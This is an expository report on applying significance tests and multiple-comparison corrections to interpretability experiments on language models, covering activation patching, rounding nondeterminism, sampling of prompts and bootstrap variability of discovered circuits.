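# Statistical significance and multiple comparisons when every unit of a neural network can be measured

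## Significance tests, error rates and the parts of a neural network

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does in terms of its internal parts. A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Anyone with the weights can run the calculation on an input, read every intermediate result, and overwrite one to see how this affects the output. Researchers often do this to thousands or millions of parts, one at a time, and report a handful as important.

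Researchers in other sciences rely on significance tests to find a few real effects among many measurements. When they run many tests at once, they make each one stricter, which is called correcting for multiple comparisons. These methods were developed for noisy measurements and small samples, and it is not obvious what they mean for a network in which a researcher can measure every part exactly.

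### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token position. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds something to it; the running total is the *residual stream*. At the end, the network turns the vector at the last position into a raw score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. It then exponentiates the logits and rescales the results to sum to one, which gives each token's probability of coming next.

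GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is tiny by current standards, but researchers still commonly study it. It has 12 layers, each with 12 *attention heads*, for a total of 144. Attention heads move information from one token position to another. Each layer also contains *neurons*, which work on one position at a time. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the vector at that position, passes it through a fixed nonlinear function and writes the result back along its own direction. *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* (2025) gives 3,072 neurons per layer, or 36,864 in total. For Llama-3.1-70B, the layer sizes in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) give about 2.3 million neurons. A part's *activation* is the value it takes on a given input.

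Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also train a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. The researcher chooses the length of the list, and each direction on it is called an SAE *latent*. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), for example, the top six latents for one head in GPT-2 small's first layer all capture the word "of".

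An *edge* is a connection through which one part's output feeds another part's input. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. Most of them, 28,512, run from one head to another. That number is 66 pairs of layers times 144 pairs of heads times the 3 separate inputs each head takes. The query and key inputs determine which positions the head copies from, and the value input determines what it copies. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, treat the same edge at different token positions as different edges, so the count grows with the length of the prompt. This report uses *unit* for any part that a study tests separately, so the number of units in a network depends on how finely the researcher divides it.

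The example task from here on comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), in which GPT-2 small continues prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and things, and scored the network by the *logit difference*, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". This equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so zero means the names are equally likely, and 3 means "Mary" is about 20 times as likely as "John", since $e^3 \approx 20$. Over 100,000 sentences, the mean was 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

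The score ignores every other word in the vocabulary. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7% for the same network on the same task, presumably because a right answer has to beat all other tokens, not just the other name. But ignoring the other words is useful because a part that raises the logits of all names equally drops out of the difference, which leaves the parts that affect the two names' logits differently.

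### Ablation and activation patching

To find out whether a unit matters for the task, a researcher changes its activation and measures the effect on the score. *Ablation* removes whatever the unit contributes. The crude version sets the activation to zero, but if later parts of the network depend on the unit's usual output, this disrupts them in ways unrelated to names. *Mean ablation* instead replaces the activation with its average over a reference set of inputs. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar but removes the information about which name occurs twice.

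They also tested a *circuit*, a subgraph of the network that supposedly carries out the behaviour, by ablating everything outside a chosen set of 26 heads. Run on its own, the circuit kept a mean logit difference of about 3.10, or 87% of the full network's 3.56. A circuit's *faithfulness* is how closely it reproduces the full network in this way. Three of the heads, called "name movers", copy the right name to the output. When the researchers ablated all three together, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that had been inactive began to copy the name. A small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence that a unit does nothing.

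*Activation patching* is more targeted. It replaces an activation with the value that the same unit takes on another input. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

1. Run the network on a clean prompt and store the activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, for instance the same sentence with "Mary" doing the giving, and record the output.
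3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but with one unit's activation overwritten by its stored clean value.

They score the result as the share of the lost performance that the patch restores:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

where $LD$ is the logit difference. If the clean prompts average 3.55, the corrupted ones −3.55 and the patched run −1.42, the effect is 2.13/7.10 = 0.30.

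One can also patch from the corrupted run into the clean one, and the results can differ. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a part C that fires only if both A and B do. Restoring A alone in a corrupted run has no effect, since B is still corrupted, while corrupting A alone in a clean run breaks the behaviour. Clean-to-corrupted patching tests whether a unit is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and corrupted-to-clean patching tests whether it is necessary. In both directions, the researcher can compute the effect directly for one unit, one pair of prompts and fixed settings, and needs to estimate only when drawing conclusions about other prompts.

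### What a significance test computes

TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for a software library used in this kind of research, runs eight prompts of this type through GPT-2 small. The logit differences are 3.34, 3.20, 2.71, 3.80, 1.72, 5.28, 2.60 and 5.77, with a mean of 3.55. These numbers are exact for the eight prompts, but the mean is only an estimate of how well the network does on such prompts in general, because another eight prompts would have given a different mean.

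The *standard error* measures how much the mean would vary from one such set to the next. It is the standard deviation of the observations divided by the square root of their number, which here is $1.37/\sqrt{8} = 0.48$. With eight observations, a 95% *confidence interval* extends about 2.36 standard errors to each side of the mean, so here it runs from 2.4 to 4.7. The 95% means that if one drew many sets of eight prompts and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true mean. An *effect size* states how large an effect is, either in its own units (3.55 logits) or in standard deviations (3.55/1.37 = 2.6). Using more prompts shrinks the standard error but does not make the effect larger.

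A significance test starts from a *null hypothesis*, a precise claim that the data might contradict. One example is the claim that on a fresh prompt GPT-2 small favours the right name with probability one half, like a coin toss. The *p-value* is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. In the tutorial, the model favoured the right name on all eight prompts, so the p-value is $(1/2)^8 = 1/256 \approx 0.004$. The researcher chooses a cutoff in advance, called the *significance level* $\alpha$ and often set at 0.05, and rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is less than or equal to it. Someone who tests 100 true null hypotheses at 0.05 should expect to reject about five of them. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) uses an equivalent definition of the p-value, the smallest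 $\alpha$ at which the test would reject the null hypothesis.

The 1/256 figure assumes eight independent prompts, but the tutorial uses four sentences, each twice with the names' roles swapped. Treating each sentence as one observation gives 1/16, or about 0.06, which is above the cutoff.

*Power* is the probability that a test rejects the null hypothesis when it is false by a stated amount. Suppose the network favours the right name on 80% of prompts. With eight independent prompts and a level of 0.05, the test rejects when the network favours the right name on at least seven. Its power is therefore $0.8^8 + 8 \times 0.8^7 \times 0.2 = 0.50$, so the study would miss an 80% success rate about half the time.

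The calculation of a p-value assumes that the null hypothesis is true, so the p-value cannot be the probability that it is true, although people very often read it that way. The difference between the two depends on how many of the tested effects are real. Suppose a sweep tests 2,000 units, of which 100 affect the output, at a level of 0.05 and with a power of 0.8. It flags 80 of the 100 and 5% of the other 1,900, which is 95. So 54% of the 175 flagged units have no effect on the output, although every one of them has a p-value of 0.05 or less. Shi and colleagues invite this misreading when they make their claim "with confidence $1-\alpha$" after a rejection. $\alpha$ limits how often the test rejects true null hypotheses, and it doesn't give any particular finding a 95% probability of being true.

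A *false positive* is the rejection of a true null hypothesis. Two error rates are common when there are many tests. The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of at least one false positive among all the tests. If all 144 heads did nothing and the tests were independent, testing each at 0.05 would give a family-wise error rate of $1 - 0.95^{144} = 0.9994$ and about seven expected false positives. The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of false positives among the results that a study declares positive (zero if it declares none). In the sweep of 2,000 units, it is about 95/175, or 54%. Correction procedures tighten the cutoff to keep one of these rates below a chosen bound.

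Some cutoffs in interpretability look like significance tests but aren't. In their experiments on the indirect-object task, Zhang and Nanda averaged each head's patching effect over 500 prompts and called a head "detected" if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean effect. They adopted the rule to avoid relying on visual inspection, and it serves that purpose. But the standard deviation here measures the spread among heads, not the uncertainty in any one head's effect. If the 144 effects followed a bell curve, the rule would pick out six or seven heads whether they mattered or not. It can also miss heads that do matter. With the logit difference as the score, it found one of the three name movers.

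### Noisy brains and a dead salmon

Neuroscientists had little choice but to use these statistical methods. A nerve cell does not respond identically to the same picture twice. Suppose it fires 10 times on average after a picture, with a standard deviation of 3 from trial to trial. Nine trials give a standard error of 1, so a difference of one spike between two pictures is hard to distinguish from noise. The number of trials is limited because the animal or volunteer tires, and electrodes reach only a tiny fraction of the cells.

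Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) covers the whole brain, but it tracks only blood oxygen, an indirect sign of activity, in small cubes of tissue called voxels that each hold a great many neurons. A typical volume has 130,000 voxels, and the usual analysis runs a test in every one. Bennett, Wolford and Miller (2009), in *The principled control of false positives in neuroimaging*, called the resulting multiple-testing problem "staggering".

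The best-known illustration of the multiple comparisons problem is a brain scan of a dead salmon. In 2008, Craig Bennett was helping George Wolford with a talk on multiple comparisons and, as he recalled in a blog post that Stanford Law School quotes, ran the scan through his ordinary analysis software to look for "active" voxels. The analysis found some. The experiment became a poster, *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009), presented at the Human Brain Mapping conference in June 2009, according to Scientific American's *Lessons from a Dead Fish*. Written like an ordinary study, the poster describes a single mature salmon of 3.8 pounds that "was not alive at the time of scanning". The researchers showed it 15 photographs of people in social situations, each for 10 seconds followed by 12 seconds of rest,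 and asked it to determine what the people were feeling.

The researchers then tested every voxel for a difference between photographs and rest, at an uncorrected p < 0.001 (a t statistic above 3.15 with 131 degrees of freedom), and kept only groups of at least three voxels. Sixteen of the 8,064 voxels were significant, and the poster shows a cluster of them inside the brain cavity. When they controlled the false discovery rate or the family-wise error rate instead, no voxel was significant, even with the bound relaxed to 0.25.

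With 8,064 true null hypotheses and a cutoff of 0.001, about eight false positives are expected. Finding sixteen is unremarkable, because the software had blurred the image, so neighbouring voxels shared their noise and false positives came in clumps. A cutoff of 0.001 sounds strict, and many researchers trusted it. For the journal version of the study, Bennett, Baird and colleagues checked the fMRI papers published in five journals in 2008 and found that 347 of 490, or 71%, had corrected for multiple comparisons. At one conference poster session, 9 of 42 had. Missing corrections were only part of the problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which applies the salmon study's lesson to AI, also lists small samples and research groups that got different results from the same data.

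Neural networks lack most of the problems that made brain data hard to interpret. Measurements have no recording noise, so the same weights, prompt and settings give the same activations. Every unit can be measured, and running more trials takes only computing time. But the number of tests has gone up. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) scores 630 million possible connections between the parts of GPT-2 small and 130 billion in Pythia-6.9B, a larger model. The Pythia count is a million times the number of voxels in a typical scan. Wang calculates the scores from the weights alone, without any prompts, but still compares each with a chance level and applies a false-discovery-rate procedure that statisticians developed for screening genes. The salmon's 16 voxels were accidents of a noisy scanner, but it is much less clear what kind of accident would produce a false positive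 among 630 million numbers computed exactly.

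## What is random in a network that can be measured exactly

When a researcher ablates one head in one way on one prompt, nothing is random, so there is no p-value to compute. Suppose a researcher ablates a head in GPT-2 small while the network reads the sentence about Mary and John, and the logit difference falls from 3.50 to 3.46. The drop of 0.04 is a *per-input effect*, the change in output that one intervention causes on one input. Repeating the measurement 1,000 times with the same settings gives 0.04 every time. The standard deviation and standard error are therefore zero, so a test that divides the effect by its standard error is undefined. One run is enough to establish that the null hypothesis of no effect on this prompt is false.

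Asiaee (2026) states this formally in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, and Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) add in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that an edge's effect becomes a random variable only when the prompts vary. A p-value therefore needs a source of variation outside this single calculation. Several sources are possible, and they support different conclusions.

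### Where variation can come from

The most common source is the draw of inputs. Méloux and colleagues define the importance of an edge $e$ as

$$\mu_e = \mathbb{E}\left[S(e, x, x_{\text{corr}})\right]$$

where $S$ is the per-input effect, $x$ is a clean prompt, $x_{\text{corr}}$ is its corrupted partner, and the average runs over all the pairs that the researcher has in mind. This $\mu_e$ is an *estimand*, the exact quantity that a study is trying to learn. The average over a dataset only estimates it, and the difference matters in practice, since the exact effect of an edge in GPT-2 small often had a standard deviation of about half its mean.

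The interventions in the formula are also drawn at random. The sentence about Mary and John can be corrupted in many ways, and each corrupted version gives its own patching effect. Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to its token embeddings, the vectors that represent the words when they enter the network. Others pick at random which parts to swap. In one of Asiaee's examples, the researcher goes through the parts of a simplified model and, independently with probability $p$, replaces each part's value with its value on another input.

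Researchers can easily confuse what they draw at random with what they choose. Drawing more swaps at $p = 0.1$ gives a more precise average over mild interventions, but raising $p$ to 0.5 changes the estimand to an average over much more severe ones. The strength of the noise is also a choice. When Méloux and colleagues varied it from 0.01 to 5, they found different circuits in GPT-2 small, and the overlap between circuits was most erratic at about 0.2. A confidence interval computed at a strength of 0.1 accounts for random variation in the noise draws but not for the choice of 0.1.

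A study can use many inputs but too few interventions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes two layers of sampling, in which researchers ask a finite number of causal questions about a network and answer each from a finite number of inputs. Suppose a researcher draws 10 random sets of heads, ablates each set on 1,000 prompts, and finds that the sets' mean effects have a standard deviation of 0.2 logits. The experiment includes 10,000 runs, but the standard error of the average over sets is about $0.2/\sqrt{10} = 0.06$, and adding prompts would hardly reduce it.

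Some tools add randomness of their own. A *probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a property, such as whether a message is spam, from a network's activations. Training a probe or a sparse autoencoder (SAE) usually involves random starting weights and a random order of examples, so a claim about an SAE latent depends on a training run that could have come out differently, even though the network itself stays the same. This randomness is hidden if the software always uses the same *seed*, the number that starts the random-number generator. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained 864 probes, then repeated the whole procedure with the same seed and the same stored activations, and got exactly the same accuracies. Khatri points out that this does not show how much the probes would change with another seed. Fixing the seed makes a result repeatable, but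 the result could still be a fluke of that seed.

Sampling text also introduces randomness. When a language model writes, the software usually picks each token at random according to the network's probabilities, so any score based on the written text varies even for a fixed prompt. For short answers, researchers can avoid this by reading the probabilities directly. If the network gives "Mary" a probability of 0.70, sampling 100 continuations and counting how many begin with "Mary" only estimates that number, with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3/100} = 0.046$. Long answers have far too many possible continuations to add up, so sampling is the only practical option.

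Finally, the network itself is the product of a random process. Training starts from random weights and uses shuffled data, so a different seed would have produced a different network. All measurements on GPT-2 small describe a single draw from that process.

### Rounding errors on graphics processors

Measurements of a network are exact only up to rounding error. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can change the result. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different sums.

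Thinking Machines, an AI company, argues that the resulting variation in language models comes from changes in *batch size*, the number of inputs that a graphics processor (GPU) processes together. Efficient software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the order of addition. On a shared server, the batch size depends on how many other people are sending requests, so the variation looks random to any one user. People often attribute the variation instead to the GPU's many cores, which finish their work in an unpredictable order. But running a language model requires no operation whose order of addition depends on which core finishes first, and the company's test program repeated a matrix multiplication 1,000 times with results identical to the last bit.

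To see how much this matters, Thinking Machines gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, 1,000 times. The software always took the most probable token, so all the answers should have been the same, but there were 80 different ones, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the model was giving Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When the company switched to operations that add in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. These operations were slower, and in a test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the number and version of the GPUs can also change a model's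 answers.

One answer can come out in eighty versions because long answers are unusually sensitive to rounding. A tiny error can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, and from then on the network is processing different text. Patching experiments mostly use one pass over a fixed prompt, where rounding can't change the text, so this kind of variation is no reason to doubt small effects measured that way.

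Khatri found that with 32-bit numbers, changing the batch size left at least 99.9% of the activation vectors at the end of the prompt identical to the last bit in two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. In a third, Gemma-3-4B, the vectors typically moved by about 5 parts in 10 million. With bfloat16, a 16-bit format common for large models, the vectors typically moved by 0.5% to 1.3%. Changing the batch size or the format changed only 0.076% of the probes' classifications on fixed prompts, compared with 12.9% for examples where the two runs had generated different text.

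Khatri tested probes rather than patching, but the size of the rounding steps gives a good idea of the error to expect in patching. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.000002 apart. Even if errors from many operations add up to several steps, an effect of 0.01 logits is hundreds of times larger. In bfloat16, neighbouring numbers in that range are 0.125 apart. If both names have logits between 16 and 32 and the software keeps them in bfloat16, every logit difference is a multiple of 0.125, and a true effect of 0.04 comes out as 0, 0.125 or some other multiple. On the normalised scale from the patching example, where the clean and corrupted prompts were 7.10 logits apart, one bfloat16 step is about 0.018.

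Floating-point noise is negligible for patching in 32-bit arithmetic, but in bfloat16 it can be larger than small effects. Overwriting a unit with the value it already has is a simple way to check. The effect should be exactly zero if the batch size stays the same, and any effect that appears when the batch size changes is rounding noise.

Low precision can also cause errors that aren't random. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *PAHQ*, cut GPT-2's weights and activations from 32 bits to 8 and ran an automated search that patches one edge at a time. On the indirect-object task, the search became much worse at identifying the circuit's edges. They attribute this to small differences that round to zero or vanish when the network adds them to larger numbers. Running the search again would produce the same false zeros, so no significance test based on repeated runs would detect them.

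### Three claims about one number

The logit differences of the eight tutorial prompts had a mean of 3.55. That number can support three claims, each of which needs a different kind of inference:

1. *This network on these inputs.* GPT-2 small has a mean logit difference of 3.55 on these eight prompts. This is a calculation, and its standard error is zero.
2. *This network on a distribution of inputs.* GPT-2 small has a mean logit difference of about 3.55 on prompts of this kind. Now the eight prompts are a sample. The interval from 2.4 to 4.7 applies, provided that they are independent random draws from a distribution that the researcher has specified.
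3. *Networks trained this way.* Networks with GPT-2 small's architecture and training data have a mean logit difference of about 3.55. The sample now consists of training runs, and there is only one. The formula for the standard deviation divides by the number of observations minus one, which is zero here, so there is no interval to report.

All three claims use the same eight runs of the network, and a writer can easily shift from the first to the third within a paragraph. "This head copies the name" could mean any of them. More prompts narrow the interval in the second claim but add no evidence for the third, because even a million prompts test a network from only one training run.

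Economists have long faced this problem. In *Sampling-based vs. Design-based Uncertainty in Regression Analysis*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) consider a researcher who has data on all 50 US states and compares the average outcome in two groups of states. The difference is known exactly, so its standard error should be zero. Researchers usually report a positive one anyway, using a formula that treats the 50 states as a random sample from an imaginary larger population. Abadie and colleagues accept that researchers sometimes care about such a population, but argue that they should first define the quantity of interest and then choose a method of inference to suit it, rather than let the choice of formula determine the quantity. Similarly, a standard t-test on every prompt in a fixed benchmark treats those prompts as a sample from a larger population, which the researcher has to define.

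### A network with 12,769 possible inputs

Language models have too many possible inputs to test them all. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, which allows more than $10^{70}$ sequences of 15 tokens. But interpretability researchers also study toy networks. A common example is a small transformer trained to add two whole numbers modulo 113, which means keeping the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. Each number runs from 0 to 112, so there are $113 \times 113 = 12{,}769$ possible inputs, and a GPU can run all of them in a moment.

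When a researcher samples $n$ inputs without replacement from a finite population of $N$, the standard error of the mean is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} \sqrt{1 - \frac{n}{N}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the effect across inputs. The second square root is the *finite-population correction*. The fraction under it is the share of inputs that the researcher has not yet tested, and only those can still move the mean. Suppose that ablating one neuron lowers the right answer's logit by 0.015 on average over all 12,769 inputs, with a standard deviation of 1.2:

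| Inputs tested | $s/\sqrt{n}$ | Correction | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1200 | 0.996 | 0.1195 |
| 1,000 | 0.0379 | 0.960 | 0.0364 |
| 6,000 | 0.0155 | 0.728 | 0.0113 |
| 12,000 | 0.0110 | 0.245 | 0.0027 |
| 12,769 | 0.0106 | 0 | 0 |

For small samples the finite population correction makes almost no difference, which is why most textbook formulas leave it out. When every input has been tested, leaving it out gives a meaningless result. A standard t-test would divide the mean effect of 0.015 logits by the standard error of 0.0106, giving a t-statistic of 1.41 and a p-value of 0.16. By the usual convention the neuron has "no significant effect", although its mean effect is known to be exactly 0.015 logits. The p-value doesn't show whether an effect of that size is large enough to matter.

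In this network the first two claims are the same if the distribution of interest weights every input equally. If it doesn't, perhaps because small numbers come up more often in some application, the researcher can reweight the 12,769 known effects and still get an exact answer.

Interventions can reintroduce sampling. Ablation needs one extra run per input. Patching takes its value from a second input, so covering every case needs a run for each ordered pair of different inputs, or $12{,}769 \times 12{,}768$ (about 163 million) runs. That is feasible for a single neuron in a network this small, but 500 neurons would need about 82 billion runs, and most researchers would rather sample.

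The third claim is still open. The 12,769 effects completely describe what this neuron does in this network, but a network trained from another seed might do the same addition with its neurons arranged differently, or use another method. Finding out requires training more networks.

### Does a complete measurement need inference?

A researcher who has measured every unit might argue that there is nothing left to infer. Statistical inference uses what has been observed to draw conclusions about what hasn't, and here the measurements have no error and no unit is missing. On this view, the researcher should just report the numbers.

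The measurements have no error apart from rounding, and no unit is missing, but for most claims the relevant gap is in something else, such as the prompts. A sweep over all 144 heads on eight prompts covers every head but only a very small sample of prompts. The scanner in the salmon study also covered every voxel, which did not prevent false positives.

Inference is basically a step from the observed to the unobserved, but a researcher can observe a whole population and still not know a causal effect. Abadie and colleagues give the example of a state minimum wage above the federal one. A researcher sees each state's average earnings either with such a minimum wage or without it, but never both. Even with data on all 50 states, half of the relevant outcomes are missing, and a different assignment of policies to states would have produced a different estimate. Abadie and colleagues call this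 *design-based uncertainty*, as opposed to *sampling-based uncertainty*, which comes from not seeing every state.

This problem largely disappears in neural networks, because a researcher can run the same prompt with and without the intervention. Suppose a researcher instead ablated a head on 500 randomly chosen prompts out of 1,000 and left it alone on the other 500. If the logit difference had a standard deviation of 1.37, as in the tutorial, and the ablation had the same effect on every prompt, the standard error of the estimated effect would be $\sqrt{1.37^2/500 + 1.37^2/500} = 0.09$. Running all 1,000 prompts both ways gives the average effect on them exactly. The average effect is uncertain again when the intervention is itself random, such as noise, and each prompt gets only one draw. The effects of the other possible draws are then missing, like the earnings under the other policy.

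Missing inputs are the more common problem, and engineers have dealt with a version of it. In *Design and Analysis of Computer Experiments*, Sacks, Welch and colleagues (1989) studied computer simulations that are deterministic and often need a lot of computation. Running a simulation again with the same settings gives the same result, so there is no noise to average out, but the engineers don't know the output at settings they haven't tried. Sacks and colleagues modeled the unknown function as if a random process had generated it, and used the completed runs to predict the output at untried settings, with a margin of error for each prediction.

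Suppose a simulation has one dial and returns 2 when the dial is at 0 and 4 when the dial is at 1. We can model its output between those settings as a continuous random walk that has to pass through both known points, with a variance of 1 per unit of the dial. The prediction at 0.5 is 3, with a standard deviation of 0.5. At 0.9 it is 3.8, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and at 1 it is 4, with a standard deviation of zero. The probabilities describe ignorance of a fixed function, and one more run at 0.5 would remove the uncertainty there.

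An interpretability researcher could do the same for the strength of the noise in a patching experiment, which can also be varied continuously. This is much harder for prompts, because the method needs a measure of distance under which nearby inputs have similar outputs, and it isn't clear what makes two sentences "nearby" for a given head. If the researcher draws prompts at random instead, the randomness comes from the draw, and there is no need to assume that the effect is smooth. But the prompts do have to be drawn at random. Eight sentences that someone made up for a tutorial are not a random sample of anything, and the standard error calculated from them won't reveal the problem.

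Some claims that reach beyond the tested inputs don't need an average. Koehler and Owen, in *Computer Experiments*, describe engineers who run a program, look at the output, change the settings and rerun it until they have a satisfactory design. A researcher can search in the same way for a prompt on which ablating a certain head changes the answer. Finding one establishes that the head *can* matter, without any sampling.

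The argument succeeds for claims about this network on these inputs. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) treats an explanation as a *statistic of a function*: a rule that takes a function, a distribution of inputs and sometimes a particular input, and returns a few numbers. For methods that depend on a network's internals, the paper replaces the function with the network's weights, so the definition also covers patching effects. On this view, a patching effect is a descriptive statistic, like a median income. A tax office with everyone's income on file doesn't need a p-value for the median, but it is still useful to ask what the median shows about the population and what it leaves out.

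Bordt and colleagues say that a statistic has an *interpretation* if it is clear which intuitive question it answers. They think many popular explanation methods lack one, and that this is a bigger problem than any lack of mathematics. One of their examples is wrongly concluding that a feature is irrelevant because a method scores it zero.

Ablating all three name movers in GPT-2 small causes only a 5% drop because other heads take over. A significance test could confirm that drop, but a reader who forgot about the other heads would still make the serious mistake of concluding that the name movers do very little. Bordt and colleagues are right on this point, since the reader would have misinterpreted an accurate number, and better statistics would not have helped.

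Their view still requires inference in some cases, because their definition includes a distribution of inputs. If the inputs are 12,769 equally likely sums, a researcher can calculate the statistic exactly, but if they are English sentences, the researcher has to estimate it from a sample. One of their own examples is a model's generalisation error, its expected error on new inputs, which people normally estimate from a test set.

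*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* raises a different objection, that descriptive statistics are fine for questions about what a network does when left alone, but many claims in the field, such as "this component implements this step", are about interventions and require a causal model. This seems too strong for the patching effect itself, because the patched network is another function that anyone can run, and its output is as easy to describe as the original's. The objection is stronger against claims that a component "implements" a step, because they imply something about interventions that nobody has tried.

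There is also a good case for skipping tests in exploratory work, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explicitly exempts research meant to generate hypotheses. Suppose a researcher patches all 144 heads on a single pair of prompts and examines the five with the largest effects. If two turn out to be flukes of that pair, the researcher loses perhaps an afternoon. A strict cutoff would prevent some of these false leads, but it would also exclude heads that matter, which may be the worse mistake at this stage. The exemption ends when the researcher reports in a paper that GPT-2 small uses these five heads to find indirect objects, because that claim covers prompts the researcher hasn't run. Patching the same five heads on 100 newly sampled pairs takes 500 patched runs, which a GPU can finish in seconds.

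## Inputs as the sample

Most claims about a unit concern one network and a distribution of inputs, so the prompts are the sample. The quantity to estimate is usually $\mu_e$, the mean per-input effect over all prompt pairs the claim covers. With $n$ independent pairs, the standard error of the estimate is $s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the per-input effects.

Even when the distribution of prompts is well defined, researchers can average a head's effect over it in more than one way. Suppose a head adds 0.5 logits to the correct name's lead over the other name when the correct name comes first in the sentence, and subtracts 0.5 when it comes second. Over a balanced set of prompts, the head's mean effect is zero, but its mean *absolute* effect is 0.5 logits because it changes the lead by that amount on every prompt.

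The normalised patching effect is also ambiguous, because it divides by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, and the result depends on whether the division comes before or after combining pairs. Suppose two pairs have gaps of 7.0 and 0.1 logits, and a patch restores 2.1 and 0.1 logits respectively. Summing before dividing gives 2.2/7.1 = 0.31, while dividing first and then averaging gives (0.30 + 1.00)/2 = 0.65. The second method weights both pairs equally, even though the corruption had little effect on the second pair.

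Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found extreme cases of this when they scored circuits on single prompts. On one prompt, the distance between the faithfulness ratio and its ideal value of 1 was 0.27 for a circuit of 31 edges and about 80 for a larger one. The worst scores tended to come from prompts where the full network's output barely differed between the clean and corrupted versions, so the ratio's denominator was near zero. In absolute terms, the circuits were usually closer to the full network on those prompts than on others.

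### Spread across prompts and error in the mean

Patching every edge on every prompt is slow, so many researchers use *edge attribution patching* (EAP), which estimates all the effects at once. It multiplies the slope of the score with respect to each activation by the difference between the activations on the clean and corrupted prompts. A popular refinement, EAP-IG (for "integrated gradients"), averages the slope over several steps between the two prompts.

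In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of exact edge effects across prompts was about half the mean, but it was larger than the mean when Méloux and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients. They correctly describe a high ratio of standard deviation to mean as a sign that an edge's score is unstable between inputs, but the ratio is a poor guide to how well a study has measured the mean.

If an edge has a mean effect of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard error is 0.005 (5% of the mean) with 100 prompts and 0.0016 (1.6%) with 1,000. For a gradient estimate whose standard deviation is 1.2 times its mean, the standard errors are 12% and 3.8% of the mean. All of these errors are small enough to tell an important edge from an unimportant one.

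The spread of the effects indicates what to expect on the next prompt. If the effects follow a bell curve, about 95% of prompts have an effect between 0 and 0.20, while the 95% confidence interval for the mean from 1,000 prompts is only 0.097 to 0.103. Testing more prompts narrows the confidence interval but not the spread. A paper that reports only the confidence interval can give the false impression that the edge has the same effect on every prompt.

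More prompts also don't remove the approximation error. In GPT-2 small, EAP's estimates were generally lower than the exact effects. With enough prompts, the confidence interval shrinks around the mean of the estimates rather than the mean of the exact effects.

### From edge scores to circuits

A few hundred prompts can measure an edge's mean effect well, but the circuits built from these measurements often change when the prompts change. Méloux and colleagues tested this with EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a larger model from Meta. They used three tasks: finding the indirect object, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing sentences like "The plan lasted from the year 1142 to the year 11" with a later year. Their procedure takes the 30 edges with the largest absolute scores and, if these don't connect the input to the output, adds more until they do.

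The *bootstrap* can show how much the sample matters. It imitates the collection of new data by drawing prompts from the existing dataset with replacement, so some prompts appear several times in a resample and others not at all. Méloux and colleagues drew 100 resamples, found a circuit for each, and compared the circuits by their *Jaccard index*, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one. The average index was 0.561 for the bootstrap resamples, 0.790 for newly generated datasets, and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts. They conclude that EAP-IG is highly sensitive to the data sample, and recommend that researchers routinely report how much their circuits vary under the bootstrap.

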